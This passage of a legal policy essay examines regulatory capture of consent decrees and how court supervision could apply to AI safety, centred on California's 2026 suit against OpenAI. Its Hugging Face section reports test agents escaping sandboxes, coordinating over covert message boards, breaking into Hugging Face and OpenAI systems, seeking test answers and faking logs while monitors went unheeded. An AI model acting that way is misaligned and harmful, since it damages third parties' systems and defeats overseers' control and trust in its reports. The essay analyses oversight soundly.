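The result could also have had an innocent explanation. The division's staff may have recommended against suing. The merged company would have about 27 percent of the market, less than the 30 percent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal. HPE argued that it would compete better with Cisco, the market leader, and intelligence officials supported the deal on national security grounds. Even without lobbying, an official might have accepted weak terms to avoid losing at trial, so capture is hard to prove from a settlement's terms alone. The stronger evidence of capture is that HPE got the terms by going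 around the staff who knew the case best.

The Tunney Act review led to some improvements in the settlement. After the public comments, the parties dropped a clause that would have limited how many Juniper employees the buyer of the software licence could hire, and let the buyer extend some contracts. But Judge Pitts refused in January 2026 to stop HPE and Juniper from combining their operations during the review, and he later held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. He wrote that anyone who suspected wrongdoing should pursue it through separate legal or political action. The Act therefore exposed the lobbying but gave the judge no direct way to penalise it.

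Similar questions surround the Live Nation settlement. In June 2026 the company told the court that President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino, had discussed the lawsuit in February, but not the "substantive terms" of a settlement (Neumeister, *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that Trump stopped by the negotiations and asked why the case was not settled yet, and that it was settled by the end of that meeting (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Settle It'*, 2026). Houghton notes that Live Nation amended its disclosure in October to add White House contacts. State attorneys general from both parties have asked the judge for details of the negotiations, according to Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*.

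### A change of administration: police decrees and Rytr

Sometimes control changes openly, because voters elect a president with different priorities. After police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville and George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, the Justice Department investigated both forces and reported patterns of unconstitutional policing. It filed a proposed consent decree with Louisville in December 2024 and one with Minneapolis in January 2025, two weeks before President Biden left office. Neither judge had approved a decree when the new administration asked the courts to dismiss both cases in May 2025, and neither decree took effect. The administration argued that such decrees take control of the police away from local communities.

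Whether a decree survived a change of administration depended heavily on timing. In 2017 the first Trump administration asked for more time to reconsider a police decree that its predecessor had signed with Baltimore. The judge refused and entered the decree, reasoning that the parties had already bound themselves. A signed agreement gives a judge some basis for holding a new administration to its predecessor's promises, but only if the judge acts before the government asks to drop the case. An entered decree is more secure because ending it requires a court order, though a judge still cannot force government lawyers to look for violations.

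Capture is too simple an explanation for the withdrawals, because an outgoing administration had tried to commit its successor to years of supervision and the successor had campaigned on a different policy. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court was wary of that kind of commitment. Whatever the motive, residents lost the federal court protection they had expected. In Minneapolis, however, a separate agreement between the city and Minnesota's human rights department remained in force under a state judge.

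An agency can end its own consent order even more easily. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that could produce detailed but false customer reviews from very little input. Rytr accepted an order that barred it from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, about a year after making it final. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commission concluded that this order did, and that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

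There is no sign that Rytr secretly influenced this decision. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the case in 2024, arguing that a tool with legitimate uses is not illegal just because somebody might misuse it. By December 2025 Trump had also removed the commission's two Democratic members, so nobody who had supported the order remained to vote on it, and no judge had to approve the change.

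The FTC had used the same power to reopen its orders when it tried to tighten Facebook's, and that dispute was still in court after three and a half years. The difference arises because a company will fight a stricter order but has no reason to fight a looser one, and the people the order protects are usually not parties to it. Renegotiation therefore tends to favour the company unless somebody else has a right to object.

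### Decrees that outlive their purpose

Decrees can also last too long. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against Hollywood's major film companies, several of which owned large cinema chains. The Paramount decrees that followed had no end date. They required the companies that owned cinemas to sell them, and restricted practices such as block booking, in which a studio made a cinema take a bundle of films to get the one it wanted.

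By 2019 multiplexes had replaced single-screen theatres, and people also watched films on television and online. The decrees had never bound Disney, by then the largest studio, because it was not a major distributor in the 1940s, and they did not bind Netflix either. The Justice Department asked a court to end the decrees, and a federal judge in New York agreed in August 2020. Independent cinemas feared that studios would bundle films again. The judge accepted the department's proposal to keep the restrictions on block booking and some related practices for two more years.

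This request was part of the review that Makan Delrahim announced in 2018. The department had stopped seeking permanent antitrust decrees in 1979, but nearly 1,300 old judgments without end dates remained. Many concerned products or companies that no longer existed. The department published lists of the old judgments, invited comments and asked courts across the country to end large numbers of them.

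Ending obsolete decrees makes sense, but a review of hundreds at once gives each one little attention, and the companies concerned have more reason to comment than the public does. In *Swift*, by contrast, the wholesale grocers fought to preserve the ban on the packers because it protected them from cheaper competition. Capture can therefore work through a rival that benefits from an obsolete decree as well as through a company that wants a decree to end. A smaller AI developer might similarly defend expensive testing rules for a larger competitor long after better tests had made them unnecessary.

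### Whether judges resist capture better than agencies

Chayes argued that federal judges were fairly safe from capture, and the recent cases partly support this. Alford and Rinner lost their jobs after opposing HPE's settlement. Judge Pitts criticised the same settlement in a published opinion and kept his job, because the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure and protects their salaries. A judge also does not need the company's goodwill and seldom expects to work for it later. Nothing in the HPE, Live Nation or police cases suggests that the company or city had won over the judge.

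But in each of these cases, government lawyers rather than judges made the important decisions. These lawyers choose whether to sue, which violations to plead and what terms to accept. After the judge enters a decree, they decide whether to investigate complaints and whether to ask for a contempt finding. A company that wants weaker supervision can therefore concentrate on influencing these officials instead of the judge. Pitts approved the HPE settlement largely because the government might otherwise have dropped its case, so a judge's independence can have little effect when the plaintiff no longer wants to win.

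A court offers better protection than an agency against an open and sudden reversal. The FTC set aside the Rytr order by its own vote, whereas the Justice Department needed a judge's permission to end the Paramount decrees. But a court offers hardly any protection against neglect, because an official can ignore a complaint without anyone's permission. An agency may do better against neglect if a statute requires its staff to inspect a company regularly, though a president can still cut their budget or replace their managers.

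These cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often courts or agencies lose control. Judges may also depend on a company in subtler ways than regulators do. A judge who supervised one AI developer for ten years would learn much of what they know from that developer's engineers and lawyers, and might come to share their view of which risks are serious. A technical committee and active opponents would reduce this danger only if they kept bringing the judge independent evidence.

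### How a decree could guard against losing control

State co-plaintiffs offer the most promising protection. The states in the Live Nation case had claims of their own, so they could continue the case when the federal government settled, and they won. In the HPE case, states joined only to take part in the Tunney Act review, so they could expose the negotiations but could not take the merger to trial without filing a new case. For an AI decree, states should therefore join the lawsuit at the start. The Google judgment also lets the Colorado group choose a committee member and block an early end to the judgment, so a change in federal policy alone cannot end the supervision.

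States have weaknesses too. Their attorneys general are politicians, and many have small antitrust staffs. They may also hesitate to burden an important local employer. HPE's investment offer included expanding a factory in Wisconsin and using more manufacturers in Texas. An AI developer could offer data centres or jobs to a state. California, home to several of the largest developers, would have a lot to lose if they moved. A coalition of states, including some where the company has few employees, would be harder to win over than a single state.

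A fixed term keeps a decree from running for decades, as the Paramount decrees did, and the possibility of an extension for breach discourages a company from just waiting for the decree to run out. The courts extended Microsoft's decree by several years because its documentation was unfinished. For four years after they expire, the HPE and Google judgments let the government pursue earlier violations. But Live Nation's decree was extended only because officials chose to act shortly before the deadline. A safer arrangement would require an AI developer to show the court, a year before expiry, that it had complied. If it could not, the decree would continue until it did. The technical committee would report on the evidence and every plaintiff could reply, so a single reluctant official could not let the decree lapse unnoticed.

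Public reports would help people notice weak enforcement. The states intervened in the HPE case after journalists reported on the lobbying. But Google's technical committee reports to the governments in confidence, and much of the evidence on Facebook's privacy programme is secret. An AI committee would also have to keep some findings confidential, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them. It could still publish how many tests a developer had completed, how many serious incidents it had reported, which deadlines it had missed and what the government had done about each one. Publishing the government's response would put any inaction on record. The judge and all the plaintiffs should receive the full report on the same day, so that none of them could later claim not to have known.

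## Whether a court could gain power over AI safety: the OpenAI cases

A government must sue before state co-plaintiffs, fixed terms and public reports can protect a decree, and what it can ask for depends on the wrong it alleges. A law on AI safety would be the most direct basis for a case about a dangerous model, but the state suits against OpenAI rest mainly on much older law, which legislators and judges developed for problems such as misleading advertisements, defective goods and polluted rivers.

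### The available legal grounds

Antitrust law has produced most of the long decrees over technology companies, but its purpose is to protect competition. A case about exclusive contracts or a merger could give a court power over who may use a developer's models and on what terms, but little power over how the developer tests them. Antitrust law could even hinder safety efforts, because rivals that agreed to delay a dangerous product might be accused of illegally restricting competition.

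Consumer protection laws forbid deceptive and unfair practices. The ban on deception gives a court some power over safety when a company has made claims about it. If a developer tells customers that it constantly monitors its models but does not, a judge can order it to stop saying so or to start monitoring. But a company can avoid such a case by promising less. An unfairness claim requires no false statement. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on a test of whether the injury is substantial, whether benefits outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. This test covers a dangerous product better than the ban on deception does, though the people harmed by an escaped model may never have been the developer's customers.

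The FTC enforces the federal version of these laws, and its interest in AI has varied. It withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. On 14 October 2026, it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of OpenAI.

Florida also sues for product liability and negligence. It argues that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI could have built a safer version, for example by following its own scientists' advice to test more. These claims suit a product that has injured a user, but a model used only for a developer's own research is not on sale. A negligence claim could in principle cover careless internal testing, but the usual remedy is damages after somebody has suffered a loss.

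A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a river or a road. An attorney general can sue without finding a customer who was deceived, and the main remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. Of the older laws, nuisance therefore best fits internal tests that threaten other people's computers.

Courts disagree about how far to extend nuisance law. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had to pay for removing lead hazards from homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling legal products. The California precedent would help a case against OpenAI, but the lead paint was still on the walls when the state sued, whereas an AI developer could argue that it had ended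 the danger by repairing its test systems.

Charity law offers the most power over how a company is run, but it applies only to OpenAI, because no charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A state attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and can question their directors' decisions before anybody has been hurt. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the public in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

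### The memorandum of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities when OpenAI wanted to reorganise to attract more investment. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI proposed instead that the nonprofit control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to object in return for the commitments in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated 27 October 2025.

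The most important safety commitment concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk limits would allow its release. The committee's chair may attend every board meeting of the for-profit company but may not be one of its directors. When deciding safety or security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

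The memorandum also gives the attorney general regular access to information. Senior people from the for-profit company must be available to meet his office every quarter, or more often if needed. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

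- a change of control of the for-profit company
- a change to that company's mission
- a change to its charter that would remove the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these proposals, but the list does not include model releases or safety incidents. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice.

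The fourth item on the list reflects California's interest in keeping a large employer, which could make the state hesitate to press OpenAI hard. Several introductory clauses describe the jobs, tax revenue and growth the company brings to California.

Delaware announced its own Statement of No Objection the next day, with much the same safety commitments. Both states required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the for-profit board.

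### Why the memorandum is not a decree

California had not sued OpenAI when the two sides signed the memorandum, and no judge approved it or made it a court order. Both sides agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and accept its authority, but this only decides where a lawsuit would take place. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Bonta would have to file a new suit, show that the commitment was binding and win an order before contempt became possible.

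The memorandum sets no penalties. Bonta's promise not to object depended on accurate information from OpenAI, so he might be able to challenge the reorganisation if the company had misled him. But undoing the reorganisation of a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars would be a drastic response to a missed meeting or a late report, and OpenAI would probably not expect him to try.

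There is also no outside monitor. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the power to stop a release, and the attorney general cannot use that power or order the committee to use it.

The memorandum is harder to end than some decrees. It has no expiry date, and only the written consent of both sides can end it, whereas the Justice Department can end some recent federal decrees early by giving notice. A new attorney general could still neglect the memorandum by not asking for meetings or not following up on what OpenAI reported. The memorandum preserved each side's rights in other litigation, so California remained free to sue.

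### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

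The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details from news reports:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a message for other agents, although they were meant to work separately. Such messages grew into an improvised message board.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand their importance.
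- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and access to the internet again.
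- **10 to 13 July:** Agents found login details for Hugging Face online and used them to break into its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains.
- **19 July:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. Agents had also gained administrator access to part of its own systems.
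- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were responsible, a day after making the connection.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it and that it then contacted Hugging Face. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In both versions, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did.

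### How the agreement worked in practice

The incident was the first serious test of the memorandum. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned over OpenAI's reorganisation, argued in September that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It asked whether the for-profit company had put the mission first, and whether the safety committee had properly supervised the company. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

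Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model's release. Other releases were delayed because the committee wanted more information. Kolter said the company had not resisted. But these decisions concerned releases, whereas the July incident happened during internal testing.

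OpenAI accepted much of the criticism of its testing. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It paused one kind of training for its newest models, further restricted their internet access, and now requires a monitoring system to read the reasoning of its more capable models during many tests and training runs. When this system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the safety committee on the new controls, and it later said the committee was overseeing the review.

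OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was a sensible period for studying the agents' behaviour, but it left out the weeks in which people at OpenAI had missed the warnings. Those weeks matter more for judging the company's supervision.

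On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the for-profit board. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the memorandum. The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could probably have required changes to the tests. But the memorandum did not require staff to tell the committee about an escaped agent, and OpenAI had no specific duty to tell the attorney general either. The quarterly meetings could easily have taken place on time without Bonta's office hearing about the message board.

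### California's lawsuit

Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the memorandum names for disputes. The defendants are the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company. California based the suit on its nuisance and unfair competition laws, not on a breach of the memorandum.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It alleges that this testing is a public nuisance because it threatens any computer connected to the internet. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure conditions with strong monitoring, when it was breaking its own internal policies.

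California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily redacted messages.

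The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct (an injunction), abate the nuisance, and give up profits from the alleged practices. It is also seeking the return of money that people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000, but counting every customer who received a misleading statement could produce a much larger sum. The injunction is therefore the more certain threat to OpenAI, and the part of the case most likely to lead to lasting supervision.

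OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). In early December the case was still at its beginning, with no reported ruling or settlement.

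OpenAI's own report makes some of the facts hard for it to contest. The company has acknowledged that it was not running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on the tests involved. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The legal questions are more open. OpenAI could argue that it never promised in its public statements about monitoring to cover every test, that a few weeks of bad testing are not a public nuisance, and that its reforms have made an injunction unnecessary. California would reply that 80 incidents suggest a continuing danger.

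The public could learn more from the case even without a decree. In a lawsuit, California can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. That should produce more information than the subpoenas did, including evidence of what the safety committee knew.

If the parties settled, the judge could enter their agreement as a decree. *Frew* applies to federal courts, so the judge would follow California's rules. The state's unfair competition law allows whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. Given what California alleges, a decree could plausibly require secure test environments, monitoring of dangerous tests, prompt reports of escapes, and an outside technical committee. Terms about how ChatGPT talks to teenagers would be much harder to justify, because this complaint concerns testing and security.

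### The other state cases

Other states have sued over what ChatGPT says to its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence and that OpenAI advertised it as safe for teenagers. The state wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent injunctions to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and collecting young children's data without parental consent. Eight more states sued in October, making similar complaints about harm to children and dangerous advice. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass shooting at a school (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

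More states may join the dispute over testing. Fifteen states, including Florida, Texas and Alabama, sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve records of the Hugging Face incident and protect employees who report wrongdoing. They also told it to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter has no legal force of its own, but Alabama had subpoenaed the company by late August. If enough of these states sued, a combined settlement could cover both chatbots and internal testing.

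### Tobacco and opioids

States have twice used separate lawsuits to put several large companies under long supervision at once. Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states, and the other four states had already settled separately.

The tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying indefinitely. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, promised not to target young people, closed several industry organisations and published internal documents. State courts entered consent decrees and kept jurisdiction to enforce them. California later enforced its decree against R.J. Reynolds over advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers. A judge fined the company $20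 million in 2002, and it then settled for about $17 million.

The states also dealt with competitors that had not signed the settlement. Dozens of smaller manufacturers later joined, and states passed laws requiring those that stayed out to put money into escrow for each cigarette they sold, to keep them from undercutting the companies making payments. This is one of the best answers to Epstein's objection that a decree burdens one firm but not its rivals. But it required legislation in each state as well as a settlement, and the parties have spent years arguing over whether states enforced those laws diligently.

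Another problem is that the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so states that depend on the money lose some of it when people smoke less. An AI settlement should avoid payments linked to the developer's revenue, because they would give the supervising states a financial reason to want the developer to grow quickly.

The opioid settlement is closer to what a safety decree would need. In 2021 the three largest American drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. States and local governments had accused them of filling suspiciously large orders for addictive painkillers. Nearly all the states eventually joined, again with judgments in their own courts. The main conduct rules last ten years, and an independent monitor checks compliance for the first five.

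Under the settlement, a clearinghouse combines data from all three distributors. Previously, a pharmacy could hide the size of its orders by splitting them among suppliers, because each supplier saw only its own shipments. Similarly, an AI developer may not know that a rival's agents have already escaped in a particular way. A shared record of incidents, open to regulators, could warn other developers. The distributors must also keep sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. A developer could likewise keep managers responsible for a model's launch from overruling the people who decide whether to stop a test.

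Getting AI companies to accept such terms would be harder. Tobacco and opioids had killed hundreds of thousands of people before the settlements, and the companies faced so many claims that they were willing to pay a great deal to end them. Losses from AI agents have so far been small by comparison. The state suits over suicides and violence could put more pressure on OpenAI, but if governments wait for claims as large as those against tobacco companies, they will be far too late to prevent the harm.

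### Objections to supervision through state lawsuits

#### Federal preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could bar states from regulating AI safety, and the wording of that law would determine whether it also blocked cases under general nuisance and deception laws. Florida has tried to reduce the risk of a federal dispute by stating in its complaint that it makes no federal claims, even where it uses a federal children's privacy rule as evidence of what is unfair. A reasonable policy objection is that a judge in San Francisco could end up setting rules for systems that people use nationwide.

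An agreed decree is less vulnerable to federal preemption than a state regulation is. After the 1998 tobacco settlement, Massachusetts tried to add its own restrictions on tobacco advertising. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the state's outdoor advertising rules for cigarettes, but the companies remained bound by the billboard ban they had accepted in the settlement. However, consent would not protect an AI decree from a later Act of Congress ending it.

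#### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, so an order to change them would be censorship. The law on this is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The objection is most serious for the suits about what ChatGPT tells people.

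California's case is less vulnerable to a First Amendment defense. Breaking into someone else's server and running a test without monitoring it are conduct, not speech, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. OpenAI might still object to publishing detailed reports, or to an order that delayed the release of a model. It could agree to both in a settlement, as the tobacco companies agreed to give up forms of advertising that a state might not have been able to ban.

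#### A burden on one firm

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had both admitted their models hacked real systems during testing, but California has not sued either company. If a decree made OpenAI wait for an outside committee before each important test, its rivals could move ahead using the same risky methods, and the public might be no safer.

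But the incidents differed in severity, and Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's to be arguably the most serious in scale, sophistication and effect. A government may also reasonably start with the company it has the best evidence against, because one case can lead to wider action. Mississippi's early tobacco suit, for example, helped lead to a settlement covering most of the industry. The FTC's demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that investigations could widen in the same way.

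California could reduce the unfairness by negotiating terms that other developers might join and by investigating comparable incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It could also agree to revisit the costliest terms if no rival had accepted similar ones after a year or two. That would protect OpenAI's competitive position, but it would let rivals weaken the decree by refusing to join. The state would therefore do better to let only the timing or cost of some duties depend on what rivals do, and to keep basic rules on containment and monitoring in force regardless. Companies that publish their models' weights from abroad would remain outside any such arrangement, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

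## One AI incident under a decree and under a statute

California's lawsuit may eventually put OpenAI's testing under a court's supervision. State and European laws already apply to frontier developers, the largest American companies have made promises to the White House, and Congress has several proposals for a federal law. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for comparing these forms of oversight because OpenAI has published the dates on which somebody could have noticed the problem and stopped it.

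### Laws, promises and proposals in December 2026

California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

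A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law gives nobody the power to stop a test or a release.

The statute defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

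In August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, and the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

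Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed a bill that sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

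In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. But they also conclude that California needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and SB 53 did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year.

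The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties started in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes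 on the market.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

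The administration has also held back models without a statute written for the purpose. In June it effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants such decisions to follow published rules. The government can evidently act fast, but a company cannot plan around criteria it has not seen, and holding back a release does not address a dangerous internal test.

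In August 2026 ARI published a detailed alternative, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. The scheme would apply to developers that pass SB 53's computing threshold and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks, would test models and inspect each developer's safety practices. Developers would have to report incidents promptly. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

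In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), another principle is that evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The rules would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well as to Anthropic.

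SB 53 comes close to one-off regulation because only the legislature can update its main definitions, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. An agency created by statute, as in ARI's blueprint, could keep examining companies and revising its standards without returning to the legislature each time. It would therefore provide continuing supervision, as a decree would. If Congress is willing to create such an agency, adaptability becomes a much weaker reason to prefer a decree.

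### A short decree for a frontier developer

These terms are invented. They assume that a state has sued a developer over unsafe testing and that the developer has agreed to settle.

1. The decree covers all training and testing in which a model can run computer code, even if the developer never plans to release the model.
2. The developer must report an incident to the technical committee and the attorney general within 24 hours after any employee or monitoring tool detects it. An incident means that a model has entered a computer or network without permission, contacted other agents through an unapproved channel, or tampered with logs or monitoring. A full written account is due within seven days.
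3. A technical committee of three experts may read the logs, alerts and incident records at any time. The developer must keep copies for five years in a place that its models cannot alter.
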